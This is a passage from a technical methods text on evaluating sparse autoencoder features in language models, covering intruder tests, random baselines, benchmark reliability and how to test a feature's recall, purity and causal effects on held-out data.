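A poor label can make a clean feature look bad, as it did with FADE. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid labels. They show a person or a language model five short passages and ask which is the odd one out. The feature fires at similar strengths on four of them and does not fire on the fifth. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

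The two researchers took the test themselves on 105 features from SAEs for SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model. They averaged 64 percent correct overall and 78 percent on the strongest firings, so a score based only on top examples would have been too high. A third of the features scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the features slightly lower scores but ranked them in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

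SAE features did well on this test, and even their weakest firings were recognised more often than chance. But like detection, the test can't show which cases a feature misses, because the four activating passages only include cases where it fires. A feature that fires only on the word "short" would be very easy to score, and the test wouldn't show that it misses all the other words that start with S.

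The score for a single feature is also imprecise. Claude saw 50 sets of passages per feature, so a score of 64 percent is uncertain by about 13 percentage points in either direction.

In a variant of the test, the feature fired on all five passages, but one firing was much weaker or stronger than the others. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak firing among strong ones 51 percent of the time, but the strong firing among weak ones only about 13 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Weak firings probably vary so much that one of them often looks more out of place than the strong one.

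### Features from models that have learned nothing

A useful check on any score is to calculate it for a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. They then calculated fuzzing scores for 100 features from each SAE.

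The trained and random versions of the largest model had similar scores. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that auto-interpretability could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

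A random network can do this well because it still gives the same word a similar vector each time. An SAE can then learn a feature for that word, and a label that names the word will predict the feature's activations. Heap and colleagues checked for this with the entropy of each feature's activation over distinct tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples that falls on token $t$. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. Features from the random models tended to have low entropy at every layer, while entropy rose with depth in the trained models.

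The high scores could still be correct. A feature that fires only on "Tuesday" detects that word purely and should work on held-out text, whether or not the model has learned anything. But the results weaken a high score as evidence that a feature represents an abstract concept such as harmful intent. Entropy is useful here because it can reveal a feature that depends on one word, such as the "let's" feature in the earlier illustration, even if its purity is nearly perfect, though it wouldn't reveal a feature that responds to a writing style.

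### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They report that these partly random SAEs match ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

Sparse probing here means choosing the one feature whose average activation differs most between two classes, then measuring how accurately it classifies new examples. Causal editing tests whether changing feature activations can change one fact in the model's output without changing others. For example, the researchers replace some feature activations on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

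The table shows results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | What stays random | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | nothing | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | every feature's direction | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | directions keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random start | 0.659 | 0.728 |
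| Frozen encoder | when features fire, apart from a learned threshold | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single random version matches the trained SAE on everything. The headline probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, and the headline editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction ($0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$).

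Interpretability scores depend on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines train their encoders normally, so their features' interpretability isn't surprising. The frozen encoder is the better comparison for interpretability and purity, and it did much worse. About 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

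The word "match" is also too strong for the other two measures. Across three layers from two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

Still, the best frozen-encoder feature for each task was right 64 percent of the time on held-out examples, even though the frozen encoder's features are close to random projections of the model's activity. Its lead over guessing was 0.138, or 62 percent of the trained SAE's lead of 0.221. Luck in choosing the feature can't explain this, because the held-out examples weren't used to choose it. The language model's activations are already organized in a useful way, so even a random direction picks up some of the concept. A held-out score should therefore be compared with the score of the best random feature as well as with guessing.

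### How reliable are the benchmark scores?

*SAEBench* combines sparse probing, auto-interpretability, causal editing and several other scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six of them. He ran each one five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, then calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise:

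$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for noise in both scores, and the $t$ value accounts for having only five runs.

He also compared some of the scores with known answers, using 35 SAEs trained on the artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench*, a perfect SAE, and some deliberately damaged ones. The table shows the scores' rank correlations with two measures of quality: how closely the features' directions match the true ones, and the features' average F1 for firing at the right times.

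| Score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with correct directions | Correlation with correct firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-interpretability | 0.016 | not testable | not testable |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.035 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.031 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.086 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 features | 0.039 | −0.03 | −0.69 |

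Spurious correlation removal starts with a biased classifier, such as one trained on data where all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the features most associated with gender. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the features that matter most to a classifier for one profession. It measures how much more this harms that classifier than classifiers for other professions.

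Neither score seems safe to use. With 500 features, both got worse as the SAEs trained for longer. Even with 10 features, the perfect SAE scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends avoiding both scores.

Sparse probing did better, especially a version that uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues instead of the original five datasets. When each probe used one feature, differences as small as 0.004 were reliable in that version. But a repeatable score can still fail to separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and applied 34 measures, counting different settings of the same score separately. Only seven showed differences between the variants beyond what chance would explain, and four of those measured reconstruction. The rankings from different scores were also almost unrelated, with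 an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for four SAEs that differed much more.

These results are about averages for whole SAEs, so a score that ranks SAEs well could still rank the features within one SAE badly. Auto-interpretability has a small margin of error here because it averages over 1,000 features, but the score of any one feature is far less certain.

One-feature probing is the easiest of these scores to apply to an individual feature. If half the test examples are positive, and the classifier says yes whenever the feature fires, its accuracy depends on recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$:

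$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{r + (1 - f)}{2}$$

The slang feature with a purity of 96.6 percent would have an accuracy of about 62 percent, because it misses three-quarters of slang. In Chanin's tests on a *Gemma Scope* SAE, the best single feature for each task averaged 72 percent accuracy. A feature with no false positives could reach that accuracy with a recall of 44 percent.

### Scoring precision and recall against known answers

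Nobody has a complete list of the concepts inside a real language model, so researchers can't be certain what a feature should represent. *SynthSAEBench* avoids this problem by building artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and recording which ones are present in each example. It matches each SAE feature to the known direction closest to its decoder direction, then calculates the feature's precision and recall for that direction.

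The best SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Dense probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common concepts averaged 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. The comparison favours the probes because their labels specify the concepts in advance. But it shows that the information was available and that the SAEs did not use all of it, even though the data fit the assumptions behind SAEs exactly.

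Good reconstruction was a poor guide to these scores. A type called the matching pursuit SAE reconstructed the activations best but did badly on F1 and on matching the true directions. The usual reconstruction score is explained variance:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}] \rVert^2}$$

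Korznikov and colleagues found an even larger mismatch in a separate artificial dataset with 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, while the TopK SAE recovered 43 percent. The recovered directions were almost all common ones, which contribute most to the reconstruction error.

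This setting may be unusually hard, since 20 overlapping directions in 100 dimensions are very crowded. The TopK advantage also disappeared on real activations, so the exact percentages may not carry over to language models. But the dataset still shows that an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the right features.

An SAE can also learn more accurate directions while its features fire less accurately. When *SynthSAEBench* made the strength of each concept vary more, every type of SAE matched the true directions better but had a lower F1. Strong examples made the directions easier to learn, while weak examples became harder to tell from noise.

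### Weighting features by how much they are used

A simple average gives a feature that rarely fires the same weight as one that fires often. Suppose 9,990 features each have a purity of 95 percent and fire on 0.1 percent of tokens, while another ten each have a purity of 40 percent and fire on 20 percent of tokens. The average purity per feature is 94.9 percent, but the average per firing is 86 percent. The average per firing is more relevant to someone reading which features fire on a new text.

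Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue for taking account of a feature's dominance, which is its share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

In the SAEs studied, the ten features that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8 percent of the activation on each input, even though the dictionaries had thousands of features. In some SAEs, the figure was above 30 percent.

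A method called DAME tests features by giving a language model a feature's label and three passages, one each from the feature's low, middle and high activations. The model has to rank the passages by activation. The score is the share of questions with all three in the right order, so guessing would score about 17 percent.

The most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8 percent, compared with 64.1 percent for the rest. The difference was small, but it held when the researchers matched features by how often they fired. It was significant in five of seven types of SAE and largest in BatchTopK SAEs, where the most dominant quarter scored 61.5 percent and the least dominant 69.9 percent. In JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, the dominant features scored slightly higher, but not significantly.

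Zhang and Wang also ran a test closer to held-out purity. In 210 SAEs trained on artificial data, they measured how far each feature's firings on held-out data stayed within a single known concept, correcting for how common the concept was. They didn't penalize features for failing to fire on examples of the concept. The dominant features again did worse overall. Dominance is therefore somewhat predictive of purity on new data, but the gap in the language-model SAEs is too small to justify rejecting a particular feature.

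Dominant features were also more likely to have near-duplicates (other features with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In the median SAE, they had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average feature. Some near-duplicates fire on different tokens, which Zhang and Wang call sharding. For example, one feature in an SAE for Pythia-160M fires on "the", and another fires on possessives such as "its" and "whose". In a sample, the first fired on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with seven in common. Adding either feature's direction to the model's activations had very similar effects on its output.

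A feature's purity wouldn't show which cases the feature might be missing, but looking up its near-duplicates is an easy way to find some. In a wider check, 21.5 percent of pairs with similar decoder directions fired in mostly different places.

### Does a clean feature steer well?

Purity, auto-interpretability and probing all depend on when a feature fires, while steering uses its decoder direction. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the features of a *Gemma Scope* SAE, so each feature still fired on exactly the same tokens but had another feature's direction. The average auto-interpretability score stayed at 0.790, and probing accuracy with five features went from 0.858 to 0.857, but the causal editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

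In an ordinary SAE, whose directions haven't been shuffled, training gives a feature a direction that helps reconstruct the activations on which it fires, so we should expect some connection between firing and steering. The Portuguese features that Tan and colleagues tested fit this, since the three with the highest AUROCs steered well and the other three had steering scores of zero. Purity didn't separate the two groups as cleanly. But six features for one concept can't establish a general rule. Over all 20 tasks, the agent whose features separated texts best was not the one whose features steered best.

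Some features have a clear effect on the output but no clear pattern in where they fire. EleutherAI describes one that fires on assorted function words and punctuation and makes words such as "she" and "her" more likely. A search by purity would miss it, and a label based only on its activating passages would be vague. Someone who wants to steer a model therefore has to test the steering directly. They should also compare it with simpler methods, because *AxBench* found that prompting worked better than steering with SAE features.

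### Do the same features come back when an SAE is retrained?

A second SAE trained on the same data often doesn't learn the same features as the first, though we might expect it to learn any that represent something real. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), which Chanin cites, found that only about 30 percent of features appeared across training runs with different random starting points.

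This makes it risky to treat one dictionary as the true list of a model's concepts, but the other 70 percent of features could still be useful. One SAE might divide "starts with L" into capital and lowercase letters, while another divides it into common and rare words. None of these features would recur, but all of them could be pure and stay pure on new text. Frozen-decoder SAEs have random directions, so two with different starting points would share almost none, yet their best single features were nearly as accurate as a trained SAE's on held-out examples.

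Recurrence doesn't guarantee quality either. Every run uses the same training data, so if a word appears in every toxic text, a feature for that word could easily recur. Common concepts are probably also more likely to recur, because SAEs recover them more reliably in the artificial tests. Retraining is most useful for checking whether a conclusion depends on one dictionary. If the best toxicity feature from each of five SAEs has similar recall on held-out text, that recall is unlikely to be a quirk of one training run, even if the features have different directions.

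### Which scores are worth adding?

The choice depends on how a pure feature might fail:

| Problem with a feature that looks pure | Scores that may stay high | Scores more likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| It fires on only part of its concept | detection, fuzzing, intruder tests | one-feature probing, generation scoring |
| It responds to a single word | detection, fuzzing, intruder tests, probing on similar text | token entropy |
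| Near-duplicates cover its missing cases | detection, fuzzing, intruder tests | decoder similarity, with a check of where each feature fires |
| Its direction doesn't produce the concept | every score based only on firing | causal editing, steering tests |

Auto-interpretability is still useful when nobody has labelled examples of the concept, because it can screen thousands of features with little effort. It adds little when labels are already available, since recall and the false-positive rate on those examples measure more directly how well a feature detects the concept.

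A high score on any of these measures still applies only to the kind of data it was computed on, as with the "living room" feature and its French translations.

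## How is a feature tested properly on held-out data?

To test a feature properly, researchers make every choice about it in advance, then score it once on texts that had no influence on those choices. They report recall and separate false-positive rates for hard negatives and ordinary text, so readers can calculate purity for their own base rate. The order of the steps matters because each one guards against an error that later steps can't undo.

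| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Define the concept in writing | adjusting the concept to fit what the feature does |
| Split the data by source or template | having the same cues on both sides of the split |
| Search only the selection set, and record how many features were searched | mistaking luck for a good feature |
| Freeze the feature, the pooling over tokens and the threshold | tuning the detector on the test data |
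| Score once on positives, hard negatives and ordinary text | overlooking missed cases, or testing only on easy negatives |
| Repeat on a shifted set | mistaking a quirk of one dataset for the concept |
| Compare with a dense probe, random features and a keyword rule | crediting the feature with something any detector could do |
| Test causal effects separately | assuming that a good detector will steer well |

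### Defining the concept and splitting the data

The definition should settle borderline cases before the search begins. In SAEScientist-Bench, one such case was an English sentence containing a list of Portuguese words. Counting it as Portuguese would have raised the purity of GPT-5.6 Sol's feature from 89 to 100 percent. Either definition is reasonable, but someone who decides after seeing the result can pick the one that gives the higher purity.

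Splitting by source puts all the texts from one forum, or all the questions built from one template, on the same side of the split. A random split by row guards against chance results but leaves shared cues on both sides. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that relies on this to find shortcuts (superficial patterns that predict a label) in text classifiers. The method first applies Fisher's exact test to one part of a dataset. This test gives the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if the pattern and the label were unrelated. Patterns that pass a correction for multiple tests, show a strong enough association and occur often enough are then tested again on other rows of the same dataset. Shortcuts pass this second test, so a feature that passes a similar test could easily be a shortcut too.

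Texts from one source also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated texts. Suppose 200 positives come from 20 forum threads, ten from each, and the feature's results on texts in the same thread have a correlation of 0.3. They then provide about as much evidence as 54 independent texts (200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)). The same problem arises when a study tests many features. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports causal support for 45 percent of 405 features, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 29 to 58 percent. The interval is wide partly because it accounts for features that share a concept. If all 405 features had been independent, it would have been about 40 to 50 percent.

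### Searching and freezing

Researchers should record every layer, pooling rule and threshold they tried, because nobody can correct for the size of a search without knowing it. Trying three pooling rules and five thresholds on 131,072 features makes nearly 2 million candidates. On a balanced selection set, a feature that is correct every time it fires then needs at least 26 firings to rule out luck, up from 22 with a single pooling rule and threshold. A wide search therefore does little harm when features fire often.

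The pooling rule turns a feature's activations on many tokens into one score for a text, and the threshold turns that score into a yes or no. Both should be chosen using the selection set. The threshold should preferably be chosen on a part of that set that wasn't used to choose the feature, because the chosen feature probably has fewer false alarms on the texts used to choose it than it would on new ones.

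*D-Scope* (2026) gives a small example of this approach, using an image generator rather than a language model. The researchers used a labelled discovery set to choose one of 18,432 features as a nudity detector, then tested it on 118 other images, 35 of which contained nudity. Its AUROC was 0.980. They repeated the experiment with five settings for how many image positions to pool over and found the same feature each time, with an AUROC of 0.979 or 0.980, so the result didn't depend on a lucky choice of setting. With so few images, the margin of error is still about 0.03.

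### Scoring the frozen feature

Positives measure recall, and hard negatives show which similar inputs wrongly activate the feature. Ordinary text shows how many false positives to expect in use. It requires the largest sample, because even a very low false-positive rate matters when the concept is rare.

A researcher can estimate the false-positive rate without labeling every ordinary text. They can run the feature on 10,000 texts and read only the few on which it fires. The unread texts may include some positives, but if the concept is rare, counting those positives as negatives hardly changes the rate.

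On the shifted set, the researcher should keep the feature's original threshold and also report AUROC. If recall or the false-positive rate gets much worse while AUROC stays high, a new threshold could fix the problem, but the researcher would need to test it on separate held-out data.

The fairest way to compare detectors is to set their thresholds for the same false-positive rate on the selection set, then compare their recall on the held-out data. A keyword rule is worth including because a feature that only matches a list of words is unnecessary for detection. Random features should go through the same search as the real ones, since the best of many random features can do much better than a typical one.

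Small differences between detectors can arise by chance. Suppose a dense probe catches 130 of 200 positives and a feature catches 118, with equal false-positive rates. If the probe catches 30 that the feature misses, and the feature catches 18 that the probe misses, two equally good detectors would show a gap of at least 12 about 11 percent of the time.

### Causal effects need their own test

Guo and colleagues prove that scores based on natural text can't in general determine what an intervention will do. Tests on natural text cover only the activations that such text produces, and steering can produce activations outside that range. Two models could behave identically on every text in a sample but respond differently to the same intervention. This limit applies to purity and every other score calculated from a feature's firings.

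Guo and colleagues used two methods to predict whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer. Predictions from the model's gradients had the right sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases where removal had any effect, compared with only 17 to 35 percent for predictions from linear probes. Some of the probe failures may have come from probes that read only the last token, because these probes predict no change when a feature fires only on earlier tokens.

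A causal test can also miss real effects. *Null Controls* measured how often this happened by running its removal test on directions built to affect one particular token. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90 percent of them. In Pythia-410M, the directions often failed to have the intended effect, so they couldn't be used to measure the test's sensitivity. Results also depended on the type of intervention. Removing a feature where it was active supported its label in 45 percent of cases, while activating it where it was normally inactive did so in 65 percent.

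*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) sorts features into three grades according to the evidence for them. The model studied estimates the direction of neutrinos from simulated detector signals, so it isn't a language model. A feature associated with a concept on discovery data is a candidate. It becomes validated if the association holds on separate data and after the researchers match positives and negatives on other variables, such as the number of light pulses. It becomes causal if changing it affects a particular output more than changing similar features does. The researchers used five separate sets of events, so that no event was used both to find a feature and to test it, and they set the passing thresholds in advance.

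Their strongest feature fired on bright events with little noise. Its AUROC on held-out events was 0.91, which fell to 0.79 after matching. Yet removing it increased the error in the predicted direction by only 0.034 degrees, about the same as removing unrelated features (0.024 degrees). The researchers then trained another output to predict the size of that error, and this output did depend on the feature. Whether a feature is causal therefore depends on which output is measured. A different feature failed validation, but removing it increased the error by 15 degrees on bright, clean events, so a large causal effect doesn't confirm a feature's label.

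### Features for uncertainty and wrong answers

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, which examines whether a language model uses the same features when it is uncertain as when it is wrong. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 14,042 four-option exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many subjects, and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the four answer probabilities. The entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one answer, and about 1.39 when it gives all four equal probability.

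Patel and colleagues used half of the questions for discovery and kept the other half for validation. In the discovery half, they labelled the quarter of answers with the lowest entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest "uncertain". They then looked for features that were significantly more active on uncertain answers than on confident ones when both were correct, and for features that were more active on wrong answers than on right ones when both were confident. In Llama, 700 features passed only the uncertainty test, 255 passed only the wrongness test, and 102 passed both. They call the last group confounded.

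The researchers didn't correct for testing thousands of features, so some of these features probably passed by luck. The categories also depended on the cutoffs. When they split answers at the median entropy instead, 90.2 percent of the confounded features stayed in their category, but only 7.5 percent of the wrongness features did.

Next, they suppressed the confounded features one at a time on the discovery questions. They kept those whose suppression lowered entropy without lowering accuracy, which left 55. Only then did they use the validation questions, suppressing all 55 together. As a control, they suppressed random features that had passed the same screen. They also repeated the whole process with Gemma-2-9B, where 39 features passed:

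| Features suppressed | Llama accuracy | Llama entropy | Gemma accuracy | Gemma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.91% | 0.824 | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Random | 61.96% | 0.818 | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Confounded | 63.01% | 0.205 | 67.85% | 0.278 |

Entropy clearly fell on new questions too, and the fall wasn't a side effect of suppressing just any set of features. The evidence that accuracy improved is weaker. On about 7,021 validation questions, Llama gained a net 77 correct answers and Gemma gained 14. Gemma's gain would be statistically significant only if no more than about 51 answers in total had changed from wrong to right or right to wrong. For Llama, the limit is about 1,500, so its gain is more likely to be real.

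Patel and colleagues conclude that the confounded features harm the model's output, but the lower entropy after suppressing them isn't clearly an improvement. A model would have an entropy of 0.205 if it put about 96 percent of its probability on one answer and divided the rest evenly among the others. Llama was right only 63 percent of the time, so suppressing these features seems to have made it badly overconfident.

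The researchers also tried other ways to screen the 102 Llama features, with these results on the validation questions:

| Requirement | Features kept | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy doesn't fall and entropy does | 55 | +1.10 | −0.619 |
| Accuracy doesn't fall | 59 | +1.18 | −0.618 |
| Entropy falls | 86 | −10.78 | −0.603 |

Selecting on entropy alone badly hurt accuracy, yet the change in entropy was almost the same as in the other two rows. Anyone who selected features by entropy and then checked only held-out entropy would have concluded that the selection had worked. A held-out test therefore needs at least one measure of how well the feature serves its purpose, in addition to the score used to select it. The same applies to features selected by purity.

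The features also transferred to other datasets without a new search. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, suppressing the features found on MMLU raised accuracy by 0.81 points in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma. Suppressing MMLU features on RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and RACE features on MMLU raised accuracy by 0.16 to 0.75 points. The smallest of these six gains could easily be noise.

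Patel and colleagues tested detection separately by training classifiers on the discovery questions to predict from feature activations whether an answer was correct. On the validation questions, classifiers that used only the wrongness features did little better than guessing, even though every one of those features had passed a significance test. A classifier that used three confounded features from layer 18 had an AUROC of 0.787. If the model answered only when this classifier gave it at least a 60 percent chance of being right, it answered 53 percent of the questions and got 81 percent of those right. But a simple baseline, the entropy of the model's own answer, did slightly better than the SAE features, with an AUROC of 0.805.

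### Testing a feature's label

Sometimes a researcher cares more about whether a feature's label holds up on new data than whether the feature itself does. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, a method that uses SAE features to suggest what predicts an outcome, such as which of two headlines gets more clicks. Their SAEs had only about a thousand features and were trained on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each summarise a whole text.

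For each dataset, a regression selected 20 features that predicted the outcome on the training texts. GPT-4o wrote a label for each feature, such as "asks a question directly to the reader". A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then marked which held-out texts fitted each label. The final test related these marks, not the features' activations, to the outcome.

Each dataset had 20 labels, so a label had to reach a p-value below 0.0025 (0.05 / 20) to pass. The search had covered about a thousand features, but correcting for 20 tests was enough because the search did not use the held-out texts. Across three datasets, 45 of the 60 labels passed (15 in each), compared with 24 for the best of three other methods. Some of the labels that failed may still have been related to the outcome, since all 20 labels in a dataset went into one regression, where a label could fail because it overlapped with others.

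This is one of the better held-out results for SAE features, but a label could pass without being a strong predictor. On the headlines, the 15 successful labels had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 when used alone, and all 20 labels together reached 0.69.

Movva and colleagues also prove how closely a label's predictive power must match its feature's. Let $S$ be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts that fit the label and texts that don't, or between texts on which the feature fires and texts on which it doesn't. In the terms used here, with the label as the concept, their result is

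$$|S_{\text{label}} - S_{\text{feature}}| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{purity}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\text{concept absent}],\ \Pr[\text{feature silent}])}$$

High purity guarantees that the two differences are close only if recall is also high. Suppose 5 percent of texts fit the label. If the feature has a purity of 97 percent and a recall of 90 percent, the two differences can be at most 0.11 apart. With the same purity but a recall of 24 percent, that limit rises to 0.80.

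Even a label that passes on held-out texts can depend on a quirk of the dataset. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) gives an example from US Congress speeches, where HypotheSAEs found that "I ask unanimous consent" strongly predicted a Republican speaker (p < 0.001). But 95 percent of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority, so the phrase may indicate which party was in control. Researchers could test this on speeches from a Congress with a Democratic majority.

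### An illustrative test report

Suppose a researcher has frozen a feature and its threshold, run it once on three held-out samples, and read the 20 ordinary texts on which it fired to confirm that none contained the concept. The counts are invented:

| Held-out texts | Feature fires on | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 positives | 118 | recall of 59% | 52–66% |
| 200 hard negatives | 14 | false-positive rate of 7% | 4–11% |
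| 10,000 ordinary texts | 20 | false-positive rate of 0.2% | 0.12–0.31% |

The base-rate formula turns these rates into a purity for any mix of texts:

| Mix of texts | Purity | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Half positives, half ordinary texts | 99.7% | 99.5–99.8% |
| Half positives, half hard negatives | 89% | 83–93% |
| 1 positive in 1,000, the rest ordinary texts | 23% | 16–32% |

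The intervals cover only sampling error, and they assume independent texts from the source on which someone will use the feature.

Reading the 20 firings matters because some may be correct. If 1 in 1,000 ordinary texts contains the concept, a random sample of 10,000 would include about ten positives, and the feature would fire on about six of them. If six of the 20 firings were correct, the false-positive rate would be 0.14 percent, and purity at the 1-in-1,000 base rate would be 30 percent instead of the 23 percent obtained by counting all 20 as false.

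In a million texts with 1,000 positives, the feature would flag about 2,588 texts, of which about 590 would be positives. That would suit someone collecting examples to read, because nearly one in four flagged texts would be positive, compared with one in 1,000 before filtering. But the collection would be skewed towards the kinds of positive the feature detects.

The feature would be a poor choice for blocking texts automatically, since more than three-quarters of the blocked texts would be harmless. It would also be a poor safety alarm on its own, because it misses 41 percent of positives. It could not measure how common a rare concept is, because it is expected to flag only 0.26 percent of texts, and false positives alone could account for all of them if the false-positive rate is at the top of its confidence interval. The report provides no evidence on whether the feature would be useful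 for steering.

If labels are available and the only aim is detection, a dense probe may well do better than an SAE feature. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs are most useful when nobody knows the concept in advance. Many other methods can act on a known concept, but they are worse at listing unknown ones. A researcher could use a feature to find a candidate concept, then collect labels and train a better detector for it.

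### Scarce labels

Rare concepts take a lot of work to test. If 1 text in 1,000 contains the concept, finding 200 positives by random sampling means reading about 200,000 texts. Searching by keyword is quicker, but it favours features that respond to those keywords. Using the feature itself to find positives is worse, because it will have fired on all of them and recall will appear to be 100 percent. A sample that combines several search methods is less biased, especially if it also includes some positives found at random.

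Concepts can be too rare to test even when labelling is automatic. *Null Controls* used the next token as the concept, but still had to leave out 191 of its 600 selected features because their tokens were too rare in the final test set. Enkhbayar describes testing features afterwards on different datasets as "expensive and often infeasible" and prefers stricter statistics during the search, though these can't detect a cue present throughout the dataset.

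When there are too few labels for separate selection and test sets, researchers can test every feature of a public SAE on a single labelled sample, correcting for the full number of features. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) describes a framework like this, in which the SAE learns its features from an outside corpus before researchers analyse their own sample. Such a test can establish that a feature is associated with an outcome, but estimating the best-scoring feature's purity or recall still requires new examples.

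### Models as judges

Language models can produce labels cheaply. Movva and colleagues spent $1.29 generating hypotheses for the congressional speeches, which included having GPT-4o-mini annotate 7.2 million tokens. But even labels with a low error rate can make a test of a rare concept unreliable.

Suppose ten of 10,000 texts are positive, and a judge finds all ten but also mislabels 1 percent of the negatives. It will label about 110 texts positive, about 100 of them wrongly. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the feature's, the feature from the illustrative report would fire on about six of the 110, so its recall would appear to be about 6 percent rather than 59 percent. Having people check the texts that the judge labels positive would remove most of this error.

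Errors that the judge and the feature share are harder to notice. If both treat rude wording as harmful intent, the judge will count the feature's false positives as correct, and purity will look higher than it is. Human labels on a random sample of both firings and non-firings would reveal the problem. The sample should include hard negatives, such as rude but harmless requests, where shared errors are most likely.

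### Reusing the held-out set

A held-out set loses its value when researchers use its results to make further choices. Suppose someone tests 20 features on the same 200 positives, and each has a true recall of 59 percent. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will have a measured recall of about 65 percent on average, with the extra six points due to luck. The gain would be smaller if the features fired on mostly the same texts.

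Test results can overstate a feature's performance without anyone intending it. A researcher sees a poor result, changes the pooling rule, and runs the test again. Or many groups use the same public benchmark and publish only the features that do well on it. The published features will look better than they are, even though each group may have run its test only once.

The simplest precaution is to make all such decisions on a separate validation set, as Kantamneni and colleagues did. If the researcher changes the feature or threshold after seeing the final result, the old test set becomes part of the selection data, and the new version needs to be tested on fresh texts. If fresh texts are too expensive, the researcher can at least report every version tested, so readers can judge how much of the best score might be due to luck.
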